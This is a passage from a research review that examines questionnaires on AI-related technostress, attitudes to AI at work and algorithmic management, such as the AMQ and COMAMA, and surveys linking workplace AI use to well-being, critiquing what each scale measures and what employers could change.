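| ChatGPT is constantly changing | Uncertainty | Dropped |

Liu and colleagues dropped the last two because they had too little in common with the other items and did not clearly belong to one factor. The item on constant change failed in much the same way as Lițan's uncertainty score. Removing it made the scale more coherent, but the remaining items are mostly about how hard ChatGPT is to learn. No item covers a heavier workload or work that continues into the evening. A teacher who learns to use ChatGPT in an afternoon could score low on technostress but work longer hours than before,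 if her school then expects individual written feedback for every pupil.

The six remaining items have an acceptable alpha of 0.793, but they might be equally consistent if they measured teachers' confidence in learning any new software.

Liu and colleagues ran further tests. Five bilingual experts reviewed the Chinese wording, and the scale was distinct from the study's measures of loneliness, effort and leadership. But they used the same 290 teachers to select the items, explore the factors and confirm them, so the acceptable fit (a CFI of 0.94) is weaker evidence than the same fit in a new sample of teachers. They report no interviews about how teachers understood the new wording and no second survey to check whether scores were stable. They also did not measure general stress or stress from other technology. A teacher who is short of time for everything would agree that she lacks time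 to study ChatGPT, and her answer would count as stress from ChatGPT.

That item is still the most useful of the six to an employer, because a school can give teachers time to learn. To find out whether this helps, researchers would need to compare schools that gave time with schools that did not. Liu and colleagues cannot make that comparison because they did not record which school each teacher worked at. Their main analysis, a path model from technostress through loneliness to effort, also starts with the teachers' scores rather than anything a school did.

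Rewording an existing questionnaire is a reasonable way to begin if researchers are prepared to discard most of the reworded items. The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, a questionnaire for the general public that is not specifically about work, began as 96 items, some adapted from scales about robots and some new. Its developers gave all of them to 604 US adults and removed items that were unclear, fitted poorly or worked differently in different groups, which left 16. By contrast, a study that only swaps one noun for another relies heavily on the old scale's reputation.

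### Stressors that the older items leave out

Högemann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, interviewed 15 young professionals in research and development, IT, finance and marketing to find out what the five technostress creators leave out. All worked for organisations that were using or piloting generative AI. For each creator, the researchers judged whether the person experienced it, rejected it or was neutral.

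No interviewee clearly described techno-insecurity, and 13 of the 15 rejected it. Five described overload, five complexity, four uncertainty and four invasion. Many did not expect to lose their jobs but thought AI would change their work a great deal. An item about job security would therefore have missed the change they expected.

Several of their worries did not clearly fit any of the five parts. One researcher complained of having "absolutely no guidelines for official use", and thought some colleagues overused the tools while others did not know what they were allowed to do. Others worried about pasting confidential information into a chatbot, about answers that changed from one attempt to the next, and about code that nobody had checked or documented. Some feared they were becoming dependent on AI. One said his programming had got worse because he relied on AI for part of it. Of the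 passages classified in the study, 14 concerned controlling and verifying output, 13 data security, 12 dependency and 8 the loss of skills.

These counts do not show how common the problems are, because they are counts of passages rather than people, and the researchers recruited the interviewees through professional networks. The interviewers also asked specifically how people decided whether to trust the output and how AI had affected their skills, partly because earlier studies had raised those problems. The interviews are better evidence that the old scale has gaps than that these gaps are the most important ones.

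The interviews also show the reasons for a worker's overload score. One interviewee in research and development expected that finishing faster would bring more assignments and more pressure. Another missed the small tasks that used to give him a mental break, because a full day of complex work left him unable to think by the evening. A marketing employee, by contrast, had more time than he needed because his employer did not realise how much time ChatGPT saved him. All three used AI to work faster, but what happened to their time and tasks afterwards differed. An employer can decide that, and could find out about it with an item such as "When AI saves me time, my manager gives me more work".

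The gap in guidelines is just as easy to turn into a questionnaire item. If workers disagree with "My employer has told me which information I may enter into AI tools", a manager could fix that in a day. Reliance on AI is harder because it depends on workers' habits as well as the rules, but an employer can still decide whether junior staff must sometimes do a task without AI.

Monitoring is missing from the five parts too. Finstad, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) added it to a questionnaire for people who work partly online in *The Emerging Technology-Related Stressors Scale*. Their 21 items cover demands from technology, privacy and monitoring, employability, and the loss of face-to-face contact. They explored the structure with 3,374 employees of an IT consultancy and confirmed it with 852 bank employees, which is sounder than using one group for both. Among the bank employees, the total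 score correlated at 0.43 with distress and −0.39 with job satisfaction.

The part on monitoring has only three items and an alpha of 0.70. One published item is "The use of technologies could compromise my privacy". The bank could learn from it that staff are uneasy, but not whether they object to keystroke logs, recorded calls or location tracking. Scales written for algorithmic management, the use of software to schedule, monitor or rate workers, are more detailed. Finstad and colleagues also wrote their scale for digital technology in general, so it does not separate AI from email.

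### Attitudes to AI at work

The best-known scale written specifically for AI at work measures attitudes, with 25 items in six dimensions. Park, Woo and Kim published it in *Attitudes towards artificial intelligence at work* (2024), after testing it on three independent samples totalling 2,841 people. The examples below are translated from the complete Spanish version in Ballester López's undergraduate thesis, *Adaptación y validación de la escala Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2026).

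| Dimension | Number of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanlikeness | 4 | AI has desires |
| Perceived adaptability | 4 | AI learns from experience at work |
| Perceived quality | 5 | AI works reliably |
| AI use anxiety | 4 | I find using AI at work somewhat intimidating |
| Job insecurity | 4 | I worry about my career because AI could replace workers |
| Personal utility | 4 | Using AI would give me more control over my work |

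Park and colleagues report that the scale has good psychometric properties and, as evidence of validity, that its scores predict recruiting outcomes. Ballester López gives alphas of 0.84 to 0.90 for the original dimensions. The recruiting result supports using the scale to study how job applicants respond to an employer that uses AI, but it is not evidence that the scale measures how workers are faring.

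Ballester López tested the Spanish version on 150 people who had used AI for work, nearly a third of whom were unemployed at the time. The six-dimension model fit the data moderately well, with a CFI of 0.916 and an RMSEA of 0.072. The total score is more of a problem. Its average, 2.84, matches the plain average of the six dimension scores, with anxiety and insecurity counted in the same direction as usefulness. With this scoring, a worker who gives AI 5 for quality and usefulness and 1 for anxiety and insecurity gets the same total, 3, as a worker who does the reverse, if both give 3 for the other two dimensions.

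People with higher totals were more anxious about technology (r = 0.30), although Ballester López expected them to be less anxious. The result is less surprising given that four of the 25 items are about anxiety. The total was not significantly correlated with depression and anxiety symptoms on the PHQ-4 (r = 0.11). Ballester López concludes that attitudes to AI are independent of general mental health, but a total that adds hopes to fears cannot establish this. Correlating each dimension separately might have given a different result. The PHQ-4 printed in the thesis also covers the past year instead of the standard two weeks.

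None of the 25 items is about a feature of a particular job that an employer could change. The items on quality come closest, since an employer could buy a more reliable system, but they refer to AI in general. The item on control is conditional, so workers can say that AI would give them more control without having used the system their employer bought, and their answer may depend on what they have read about AI.

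Gnambs (2025) presents a nine-item scale of attitudes toward AI, with three items each on work, healthcare and education. In a test on 1,083 people in Germany, the scale worked the same way across sex, age, education and employment status, so researchers can compare groups such as employed and unemployed people with more confidence than most AI attitude scales allow. The three items on work are enough to track public opinion over the years but too few to diagnose a problem in one office.

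Attitude scales can still be useful when an employer introduces a tool. *Are you afrAId?* describes a study that measured the attitudes of 67 employees at a European industrial company before a generative AI chatbot arrived and again a month later. If attitudes improve, staff may be more willing to use the chatbot, but they may also be working through their lunch breaks to keep up with it. The employer would need a separate measure of strain to detect that.

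### Fear of being replaced

In 2018 Brougham and Haar introduced a narrower idea, STARA awareness, which is how far employees believe that smart technology, artificial intelligence, robotics and algorithms (STARA) could replace them. Finstad and colleagues cite this work and a later study of hotel employees as evidence that the threat of replacement is linked to depression, cynicism, lower job satisfaction and plans to quit.

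Expecting to be replaced is different from worrying about it. A clerk who retires next year may be certain that software will do her job and not mind. Park and colleagues' job insecurity dimension covers both. In the Spanish version, three items begin with "I worry" and one with "I think", as in "I think that my job could be replaced by AI". The "I think" item had the lowest loading of the four, 0.67, while the item on worry about one's career had 0.92. This is weak evidence, from one sample, that respondents notice the difference.

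An employer can do something about the fear, for example by promising not to cut jobs or by paying for retraining. But a high score does not show that the employer caused the fear. One programmer told Högemann and colleagues in an interview that articles about AI replacing programmers made him question his own skills. If a survey follows a week of such articles, scores may rise even in companies that have not changed anything.

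Researchers also classify nearly the same fear about job loss in different ways. Liu and colleagues include concern about job security because of ChatGPT in their technostress score. Park and colleagues treat worry that AI will replace one's skills as part of an attitude. Finstad and colleagues list "My job future is uncertain due to technology" as a stressor under employability. A study that correlated "attitudes to AI" with "AI technostress" could therefore find a relationship partly because both measures include questions about job loss.

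Attitude to AI, fear of job loss, stress and well-being can vary independently. A translator may admire an AI tool, expect to lose her job to it within five years, find checking its drafts exhausting, and still be happy with her life. Di Stefano and colleagues found that radiology staff with more favourable perceptions of AI reported more technostress, after controlling for how far they accepted AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. The study had 71 participants and its two measures of opinion were closely related, so the result may be a statistical accident. It is still a reason to measure stress directly instead of inferring it from a favourable attitude.

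The distinction affects what an employer should do. Demonstrations and training might improve the translator's attitude, which was already good, but they would not relieve her exhaustion. For that, she would need fewer drafts to check or more time to check them.

### The Job Perception Inventory

A German team designed the Job Perception Inventory (JOPI) for workplaces that are about to introduce AI. It covers more of the steps between design and well-being than the other questionnaires in this group. One section covers work characteristics such as autonomy and time pressure. Another covers job identity, including which kinds of task people see as central to their work. A third contains established scales of job satisfaction, engagement, flow and self-efficacy, along with the WHO-5. The last evaluates the AI system itself. The team recommends using the inventory before, during and after the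 system's introduction.

The section on identity is unusual because employers could use it before deciding which tasks to give to AI. If speech therapists identify most with helping people and least with paperwork, a clinic has a reason to give AI the paperwork and leave patient care to the therapists. The team wrote 33 items for 11 kinds of task, but the answers formed only five groups: challenging, social, creative, socially useful and status-related tasks. The items on hands-on work mostly joined the social group, probably because speech therapists do their practical work with patients. Factory workers' answers to the same items might group differently.

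The evaluation section has 13 items on working with the AI as a team, five on whether it fits the worker's tasks, and three on well-being. Some describe things an employer could change. "The AI system takes over tasks that I actually enjoy" is about how tasks are divided, and another item is about being left with the boring ones. Others are about whether someone who understands the work helped develop the system. If staff at a clinic give poor ratings on these items, the clinic can review which tasks it handed over or whom it consulted.

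The evidence for the inventory comes from people who had not used the system. The team recruited 197 speech therapists in 2022, but only 66 finished the survey. They first answered questions about their present job. Then they saw text, pictures and a video about a real app that helps patients practise speaking, and answered again as if they were using it. The test could show whether answers to the items correlate, but not whether the inventory detects a change in an actual job.

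The three well-being items are also narrower than their name suggests, covering only comfort with the AI system and the expectation that it will be enjoyable and helpful in the long run. Their alpha of 0.89 is high, but they correlated at 0.85 with the teamwork items and at 0.79 with the fit items, so it is doubtful that therapists were reporting three separate things. They may have been reporting how much the app appealed to them. Only correlations within each section of the inventory were published, so it is unknown whether people who scored higher on the well-being items also scored higher on the WHO-5.

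In the factor analysis, the three teamwork items about losing enjoyable tasks, being left with boring ones and wondering whether to continue in the job formed a factor of their own. The developers attribute this to the negative wording and recommend ignoring the separate factor. They may be right, since people often answer negatively worded items differently, but these items also differ from the rest in content. A therapist could find that she and the AI complement each other well and still resent the tasks it has left her. An employer who averaged all 13 items could miss that resentment, so reporting the three separately would be safer until someone tests positively worded versions.

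The inventory also leaves out detail to keep the questionnaire short. Its three items on autonomy replace a longer scale that distinguished scheduling, methods and decisions, so they could miss the pause that the call-centre agents lost. It has no items on overruling the AI or on what the system records about its user.

### A well-being scale that cannot be traced

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), the working paper that faults existing scales for leaving out design choices, lists an "AWWB Scale" (AI Workplace Well-Being Scale) among its examples of validated instruments. Going by its name, that scale would be the obvious place to look for a measure of well-being specific to AI.

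The working paper credits the well-being measure to the same article as the attitudes scale. But the abstract of that article, by Park and colleagues, describes a single scale, with the 25 items and six dimensions in the table above, and does not mention a measure of well-being. A web search for the measure's full name does not find it. The citation is probably a mistake, although a scale could exist under another name. Without items, a sample or any results, the well-being measure should not count as available.

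Two newer scales, Gnambs's scale and the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (both 2025), measure attitudes, not well-being. The working paper also mentions a 16-item technostress scale adapted for AI, which would measure stress. The closest to an AI-specific well-being scale with published items is the three-item scale in the Job Perception Inventory, but its items are mostly about liking the system.

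The working paper also wrongly describes the attitudes scale and the SMART model as measures of well-being outcomes. The attitudes scale records opinions and fears, and SMART records work characteristics, which are a step closer to the employer's decisions than well-being outcomes are. The paper's broader complaint is better supported, because most of the items in these questionnaires do not refer to anything an employer decided. A few scattered items do, such as those on teachers' lack of time to learn and therapists' loss of enjoyable tasks, but even these record the worker's experience of an arrangement without identifying the arrangement.

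More direct items would not be hard to write. "I don't have enough time to study and improve ChatGPT skills" could become "My school gives me paid time to learn ChatGPT". An item on control could become "I can reject the system's suggestion without asking a manager". Researchers could then put the same questions to the school or the manager and compare the answers, because workers can report only the arrangements they know about. A teacher knows whether she had paid time to learn, but she may not know whether the school records what she types.

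## Questionnaires about being managed by algorithms

In algorithmic management, software does part of a manager's job. Many items in questionnaires about it describe what the software does, so the answers point more directly to design choices than scores on technostress or attitude scales do. For example, if couriers agree that an app sets their breaks, the company that runs the app knows which setting to look at.

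Much of the research concerns gig workers, who take individual jobs through platforms such as Uber or Amazon Mechanical Turk and may be managed only by software.

### The Algorithmic Management Questionnaire

The Algorithmic Management Questionnaire (AMQ) has 20 items on five things that software can do: monitor workers, set their goals, schedule them, rate their performance and determine their pay. Workers answer on a seven-point scale of agreement. Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues tested it on three samples of gig workers, 1,332 people in total (*Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire*, 2023). One of the four items on pay is "An automated system is responsible for calculating my pay, with no human intervention" (quoted in Semujanga and Parent-Rocheleau, *Time-Based Stress and Procedural Justice*, 2024). Few questionnaire items correspond so closely to a design decision, since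 a platform could change the answer by having a person check each deduction before it takes effect.

Gig workers who reported more algorithmic management also reported less job autonomy and less complex work. Algorithmic management was linked to work engagement indirectly, through these two work characteristics. These findings cover most of the chain from a design decision to well-being, but they start with workers' perceptions of the software. Supplementary analyses by Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues indicate that the scores reflect which functions were actually present, rather than just personal impressions.

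The five parts also combine into an overall score but, as with the totals of other scales, an employer cannot tell from it what to change.

### The theory behind COMAMA

In *Algorithmic management*, Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues (2025) object that the AMQ lists managers' functions without a psychological theory of how those functions affect the worker. Their own questionnaire measures the "completeness of algorithmic management" (COMAMA). It is based on action regulation theory, which explains how people steer their own actions. According to the theory, work is good for people when their actions are complete in two senses. An action is sequentially complete when the worker sets the goal, plans and schedules the task, carries it out and gets feedback on it. It is hierarchically complete when it requires thought as well as routine.

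A warehouse worker who packs parcels might decide which order to start with, choose a box, take a break after a batch and check her own work. If software tells her which item to fetch, which box to use and how much tape to cut, and then scores her speed, she is left with only the physical part. As the software takes over more steps, the algorithmic management becomes more complete and her own actions become less so.

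The theory does not imply that taking over a step is always harmful. Planning takes effort, so software that plans the work may reduce strain while making the job duller. Quick feedback from an app can make people feel competent, but they learn little from it if they don't know which data it uses. These are good reasons to look at each function separately, but Röttgen and colleagues expect the functions to act together and consider the total score more informative than the separate scores taken together.

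COMAMA leaves out pay and discipline because these influence a worker's actions less directly. So if a platform switched from hourly pay to pay per delivery, couriers' COMAMA scores might stay the same.

### How 23 items became 11

The team began with 23 items adapted from an established German questionnaire on stressors at work. In interviews, seven people who were at least partly managed by software, most of them food couriers, thought aloud about each item. The team then reworded some items to change how binding the software's instructions sounded, and added four new ones, including one on the number of assignments.

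Ten psychologists then sorted the 27 items into goal setting, action planning, scheduling, monitoring and feedback, or into a sixth category for items that fitted none of these. Between 40% and 100% of them put an item where the team had intended. The team kept the two items with the highest agreement in each category, plus a third on scheduling. To measure agreement on the final 11, it used Fleiss' kappa:

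κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.754, so the experts' agreement was about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect. This figure is inflated because the team had chosen these items for their high agreement. The method also favours typical items over ones that matter to workers but are hard to classify. The final version has no item on the number of assignments, although the interviews had led to one.

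The table lists shortened versions of four items from the English translation in *Completeness of Algorithmic Management Questionaire*, an appendix to the preprint. The last column adds invented examples of what an employer could change.

| Part | Items | Example, shortened | A possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | 4 | Software specifies which tasks I have to complete | Workers choose from a list of open tasks |
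| Scheduling | 3 | Software specifies when I take breaks | Workers start their own breaks |
| Monitoring | 2 | Data on how I carry out my work is constantly assessed | The system stops recording movements |
| Feedback | 2 | Software gives me feedback on my speed or friendliness | The system reports errors but not speed |

Directing combines goal setting and action planning. The team had planned to keep them apart, but the two correlated at 0.78 among 335 clickworkers, who do small online tasks such as training AI systems. In a further sample of 100 warehouse workers, the four-part structure fitted best, with a CFI of 0.987 and an RMSEA of 0.039. A single factor fitted badly (0.791 and 0.149). However, that sample is small, and the margin of error for the four-part structure's RMSEA extends to 0.097, which would be close to poor. Merging the two also means that a directing score does not show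 whether software decides what people do or how they do it.

COMAMA scores correlated at 0.71 with the AMQ, but at only 0.23 with a scale of how practical the technology was to use. The weaker correlation suggests that COMAMA measures more than whether workers like the technology.

Röttgen and colleagues also compared two groups that should differ. On the five-point scale, the clickworkers averaged 2.57, much higher than the 1.79 averaged by a mixed sample of 273 employees. The team recruited the 100 warehouse workers because logistics was among the first traditional industries to adopt algorithmic management, but they averaged only 1.74. Perhaps their warehouses used little of it, or perhaps the workers did not notice it. We can't tell, because nobody recorded what software the warehouses had.

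### Autonomy, pace and irritation

The six samples contained 1,005 workers in total, all in Germany. The last study used three of these samples: 118 clickworkers, 137 warehouse workers and 42 people in delivery services. They completed COMAMA and short scales of work pace, job autonomy and irritation, a form of strain in which people cannot stop thinking about work or become short-tempered.

| Measure | Sample item | Correlation with COMAMA | Coefficient in the model |
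|---|---|---|---|
| Work pace | "Do you have to work very fast?" | 0.15 | 0.351 |
| Job autonomy | "The job allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own" | −0.14 | −0.148 |
| Irritation | "Even at home I often think of my problems at work" | 0.24 | 0.301 |

The coefficients compare people of the same gender, age group and type of job. They are in standard deviations, so a worker whose COMAMA score is one standard deviation higher has an autonomy score about 0.15 standard deviations lower, which is only about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale. The difference in pace is about a third of a point. The coefficient for irritation is also adjusted for pace and autonomy, so most of the link with irritation is not explained by either.

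The coefficient for pace is more than twice the plain correlation, probably because of the mix of jobs. Warehouse workers reported much less algorithmic management than the other two groups but worked at least as fast, so pooling all three hides part of the relationship.

The model as a whole does not fit well. Röttgen and colleagues aimed for a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08, but the final model reached 0.871 and 0.080, which they call acceptable. The measurement of COMAMA alone fitted well in the same sample, so the poor fit comes from elsewhere in the model, and the three coefficients should be read as approximate.

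The scores on the four parts are more useful than the total. Monitoring correlated with irritation at 0.33, while directing correlated at 0.11, which is too low to distinguish from chance in this sample. An employer who wants to reduce strain therefore has more reason to start with what the system records than with how it assigns tasks.

Scheduling, where software decides when people work, had almost no correlation with autonomy (−0.05), because the autonomy items come from a subscale on decision-making and do not cover timing. The call-centre agents who lost their pause could therefore agree with COMAMA's item on breaks without scoring lower on autonomy.

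### Guidance, tracking and support for autonomy

The Perceived Algorithmic Control Questionnaire (PACQ) has three parts and, like the AMQ, is based on what managers do. Röttgen and colleagues credit it to Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic control as a double-edged sword*.

| What the software does | AMQ | COMAMA | PACQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets goals, tasks or methods | Goal setting | Directing | Instructive guidance |
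| Fixes working times | Scheduling | Scheduling | No separate part |
| Collects data on the work | Monitoring | Monitoring | Process monitoring |
| Judges performance | Performance rating | Feedback | Feedback evaluation |
| Determines pay | Compensation | No separate part | No separate part |

Results from a similar scale suggest that the parts should not be added together. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 608 food-delivery workers in China for *Perceived Algorithmic Control and Work Engagement in Platform Gig Work*, using 11 items on guidance, tracking and "behavioral constraints", which include rankings and timed cash rewards. Workers who reported more guidance were less exhausted (a coefficient of −0.138), while those who reported more tracking or more constraints were more exhausted (0.101 and 0.095). If a platform improved its directions and tightened its tracking in the same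 month, the total score would rise but exhaustion might not change.

The finding on guidance depends partly on the wording. One of the four guidance items is "The algorithm intelligently allocates my work tasks". A courier whose app keeps sending her across town for small orders would probably disagree, even though the algorithm allocates all her tasks, and she may also be more tired than her colleagues. The item therefore measures both whether the software allocates tasks and how well the worker thinks it does so, and some of the apparent benefit of guidance may come from the quality of the guidance. COMAMA's developers tried to avoid this problem by wording their items as neutrally as possible.

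Perceived algorithmic autonomy support is the extent to which workers feel that an algorithm leaves them room to act as they choose, so it describes their experience more than the software. For *Who's the Boss?*, Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2021) interviewed Uber drivers, wrote questionnaire items based on the interviews, and tested a final set of 13 with data from 435 drivers. Drivers with higher scores were more satisfied with their jobs and felt more supported by the organisation.

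The 13 items form four parts, which Jabagi and colleagues treat as ingredients of the overall score. These parts need not rise and fall together, as they should in most scales, where the parts are meant to be signs of one underlying thing. This suits design decisions, because a platform can improve one part without changing the others. But as with felt autonomy in general, a low score does not identify the cause. A driver may feel unsupported because the app hides the destination until she accepts a ride, or because she has had a bad week.

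*Perceived Algorithmic Control* (Alizadeh, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) makes finer distinctions with a longer questionnaire, using 33 items to cover seven forms of control. *Algorithmic Competency of On-demand Labor Platform Workers* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the workers themselves. Its 12 items cover how well drivers and couriers understand the algorithm, how much they trust it, and how well they use it to their advantage and make up for its faults. One driver interviewed for the study knew that the map of busy areas could be five minutes out of date. A platform might respond to low scores by training workers, but it could also fix the map.

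### Does it help to know how pay is calculated?

A survey can also test whether a design feature changes the effect of algorithmic management. Semujanga and Parent-Rocheleau did this with transparency about pay. They asked 962 gig workers, mostly in the United States, how far an automated system determined their pay, whether they thought the procedures were fair, and how much they had to rush. Four more items, such as "I am aware of how the automated system calculates my remuneration", measured transparency.

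The researchers expected people with more automated pay to find it less fair and more stressful, and expected transparency to weaken both effects. Stress was higher where pay was more automated (a coefficient of 0.23), as they predicted, but so was perceived fairness (0.24). The researchers suggest that gig workers expect software to run everything and see human intervention as a risk. For example, an Uber driver may trust a formula more than a manager who has favourites.

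Transparency slightly strengthened the link between automated pay and fairness (interaction coefficient 0.05) but had no detectable effect on the link between automated pay and stress. This would make sense if the stress comes from the pay system itself, since a courier who earns money only while delivering has to hurry whether or not she knows the formula. If so, a platform could seem fairer by publishing its formula, but it would have to pay for waiting time to reduce the rush.

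The survey cannot establish that, however, because it measured how transparent workers thought their platform was and did not record what the platform disclosed. Two drivers on the same platform could rate its transparency differently because only one had read the help pages. One of the transparency items is about how easily workers can predict their pay, and a worker paid a fixed fee per task could agree with it even if the platform explained nothing. Semujanga and Parent-Rocheleau also note that transparency seemed to predict fairness directly more than it changed the effect of automated pay.

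Transparency may matter in other ways for ordinary employees. *The power of precision* (2025) reports that algorithmic monitoring and performance management were associated with better well-being at work, and that transparency strengthened the association. It measured overall well-being and looked at software that rated people's work, so the findings of the two studies can both be correct.

Researchers have also examined workers' say over their tools in this way. Kara, Gül and colleagues (2026), in *The moderating role of techno-related control in the relationship between algorithmic management*, gave the AMQ to 372 coaches, sport managers, academics and other sport professionals in Türkiye. Higher scores were associated with more technostress, but the slope was 0.47 for people with little choice of which technology to use and how, and 0.29 for people with a lot. This suggests that employers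 could try giving workers more choice, although the difference in slopes explained only 2.1% of the variation in technostress.

### From a function to a setting

These questionnaires weaken the 2026 working paper's claim, made in support of its own index, that existing scales ignore design choices. The AMQ and COMAMA have items on whether software sets breaks, tracks movements or calculates pay, all of which an employer can change. But these items identify what the software does, and an employer usually has to decide how to configure it. For example, two scheduling apps may both set a nurse's shifts, but only one lets her swap with a colleague. She could give the same answers about both on COMAMA, which has no item on refusing or overruling the software.

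The items can also describe work that is managed by people. Röttgen and colleagues define algorithmic management as control without the explicit involvement of human managers, but most COMAMA items refer only to "information technologies (e.g., software, apps)". A nurse whose supervisor writes the rota by hand and posts it in an app might agree that an app specifies her working days. The AMQ's pay item avoids this problem by including the words "no human intervention".

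It is harder to judge whether differences in scores come from differences in software. Shi and colleagues say that the main platforms in their sample had broadly similar arrangements for assigning and delivering orders. If so, much of the variation in how their couriers described the algorithm came from the couriers. In Kara and colleagues' survey, all 25 correlations between the AMQ's five parts and the five technostress creators were between 0.34 and 0.41. Scheduling by software correlated almost as strongly with fear of losing one's job (0.36) as with overload (0.39), though it should have more to do with overload. Average AMQ scores were also much the same at sports clubs, universities and fitness centres. The systems may have been alike, but a general feeling about workplace technology would produce the same pattern. Kara and colleagues did not record how automated the systems were or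 what they produced, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

Researchers could separate them by surveying several people who use the same system. Suppose 20 call centres each have their own version of a tool, and every agent in a centre works with the same settings. If the variance in COMAMA scores is 0.3 between centres and 0.6 among agents within a centre, the share that lies between centres is:

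0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33

At most a third of the variation could then come from differences in the settings. The rest would come from chance, what agents notice and how they interpret the items. Röttgen and colleagues believe such distortions are small because the items concern facts, and they find it implausible that strain "causes" algorithmic management. But strain can affect how people report algorithmic management. Shi and colleagues point out that workers already under stress may pay more attention to monitoring and penalties.

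Shortening a questionnaire can distort results in a different way. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (Ma, Chen and Jing, 2026) cut the AMQ to four items for a survey of 338 employees in China. One item measures how far algorithms limit people's freedom to make decisions, which is not among the AMQ's five functions. The researchers then used the score to predict frustrated autonomy, so some of the relationship between the two comes from overlap in what they measure.

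The samples also limit what the scales can be used for. The AMQ, COMAMA and the autonomy support scale relied heavily on platform and warehouse workers, and their items suit software that gives orders. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft contracts might answer "not at all" to every item in COMAMA, even if the chatbot has taken over the part of her job she liked best or doubled the number of contracts she has to check. Surveys such as AIM-WORK, the basis of *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, extend measures of algorithmic management to regular jobs across the EU, but studying assistants that help without managing anyone requires different questions.

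Most of the studies also questioned people only once. The coefficients from COMAMA, the survey on pay and the study of Chinese couriers all come from comparing different workers at one time, and people who accept heavily managed jobs may differ from people who avoid them. A delivery platform could do better with little effort, since it knows when it changes a setting. It could give the same couriers the AMQ and a measure of time pressure before and after it started paying for waiting time, and do the same in a city where the pay rules had not changed.

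## Surveys that relate AI use to workers' well-being

A survey can compare workers who use AI with workers who do not, and it costs far less than a trial. National surveys ask thousands of people a few questions. Employee surveys ask a few hundred people many more questions, usually to test a theory about how AI affects them, such as by making their jobs feel less secure. In both kinds of survey, the workers who use AI differ from those who do not in many other ways, so a gap in well-being can have causes unrelated to AI.

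### The US household survey of March 2026

*Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 6,238 employed adults to a nationally representative US household survey. The survey asked whether they had used AI for each of 11 kinds of work task, such as coding, customer support and writing. The researchers used the number of "yes" answers as their exposure measure, the part of a study that records how much AI, or what kind, a worker encounters. Just over half of workers (51.7%) had used AI for at least one kind of task, most often to search for information or technical help.

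Respondents also rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, reported how often they felt lonely, and completed the PHQ-4. Bather and colleagues counted a PHQ-4 score of 6 or more as moderate-to-severe distress. The table shows how the outcomes differed for workers whose AI count was one standard deviation higher, or about three more kinds of task. Each row keeps the adjustments from the row above.

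| Adjusted for | Life satisfaction (standard deviations) | Feeling lonely (ratio) | Distress (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, marital status | +0.10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Education, income, region | +0.08 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Occupation, days of telework | +0.11 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

After all the adjustments, people who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with life, but loneliness was 13% more common among them. Since 26.4% of all workers felt lonely at least sometimes, a 13% increase would bring the figure to about 30%. The link with distress was not significant, but the margin of error runs from 13% less common to 20% more common, so distress could still affect as many as 9% of heavier users instead of 7.5%.

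The link with loneliness appeared only after the researchers adjusted for education, income and region. Differences in income had probably masked it. Among AI users, 42% lived in households with incomes of at least $150,000 a year, compared with 17% of non-users, and people in such households were much less likely to feel lonely. Heavier users were therefore lonelier than other people with similar incomes, but hardly lonelier than workers in general.

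Bather and colleagues suggest that people who ask a chatbot for help have fewer casual conversations with colleagues. The survey did not ask how often people talked to their colleagues, which would have helped to test this explanation. The researchers also point out that lonely people may avoid colleagues and turn to AI instead. They argue that remote work does not explain the result, because the link grew stronger when they adjusted for telework. But they adjusted for occupation in the same step, so either adjustment could explain the increase from 1.10 to 1.13, which is small compared with the margin of error (1.02 to 1.25).

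The count is crude because it ignores how often someone uses AI for each task. A lawyer who has drafted every letter with AI for a year scores 1 if she uses it for nothing else, while a colleague who tried it once for each of seven kinds of task scores 7. The answers to the 11 questions roughly show which tasks AI takes on, which is a design decision if the employer chose them, but adding up the answers discards this information. Since the data are public, other researchers could compare people who use AI for customer support with people who use it for coding. They still could not tell whether a support agent may ignore the AI's suggested reply or has to send it.

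### Who works with AI in the first place

A Finnish survey shows how much of a link between AI and well-being can come from the kinds of people and jobs involved. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses 2023 data on a representative sample of 5,742 employees, with a response rate of 71%. Respondents reported whether their workplace used AI and whether they were personally involved with it. Only 9% were personally involved, and another 19% worked somewhere that used AI but were not involved with it.

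| Compared with workplaces without AI | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction: personally involved with AI | +0.134 | +0.053 |
| Job satisfaction: AI at the workplace, not involved | +0.098 | +0.026 |
| Work engagement: personally involved with AI | +0.217 | +0.103 |
| Work engagement: AI at the workplace, not involved | +0.121 | +0.036 |

Before adjustment, AI users were more satisfied with their jobs by 0.134 points on a five-point scale, and their colleagues who did not use the AI were more satisfied by nearly as much. This suggests that most of the difference came from the workplaces that had adopted AI by 2023, which mainly employed managers and professionals. When the researchers compared people with similar occupations, education, health and other characteristics, neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

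People who were personally involved with AI, however, remained more engaged after adjustment, by about 12% of a standard deviation. Among the 99 people who said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to their work, the gap was 36% of a standard deviation. AI may have made their work more absorbing, or enthusiastic people may have sought out jobs with new technology. Bryson and colleagues also used official registers to adjust for employment and earnings back to 2010, and the results barely changed. That makes it less likely that AI users were more engaged simply because they had more successful careers, but it doesn't rule out differences in traits such as curiosity, which the registers don't cover.

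In another check, the researchers compared people with similar opportunities for development and similar support from their supervisors, and the results became a little weaker. Adjusting for more factors is not always better, though, because if AI had given some people more chances to learn, this comparison would have removed part of AI's effect.

### Surveys across Europe and a German panel

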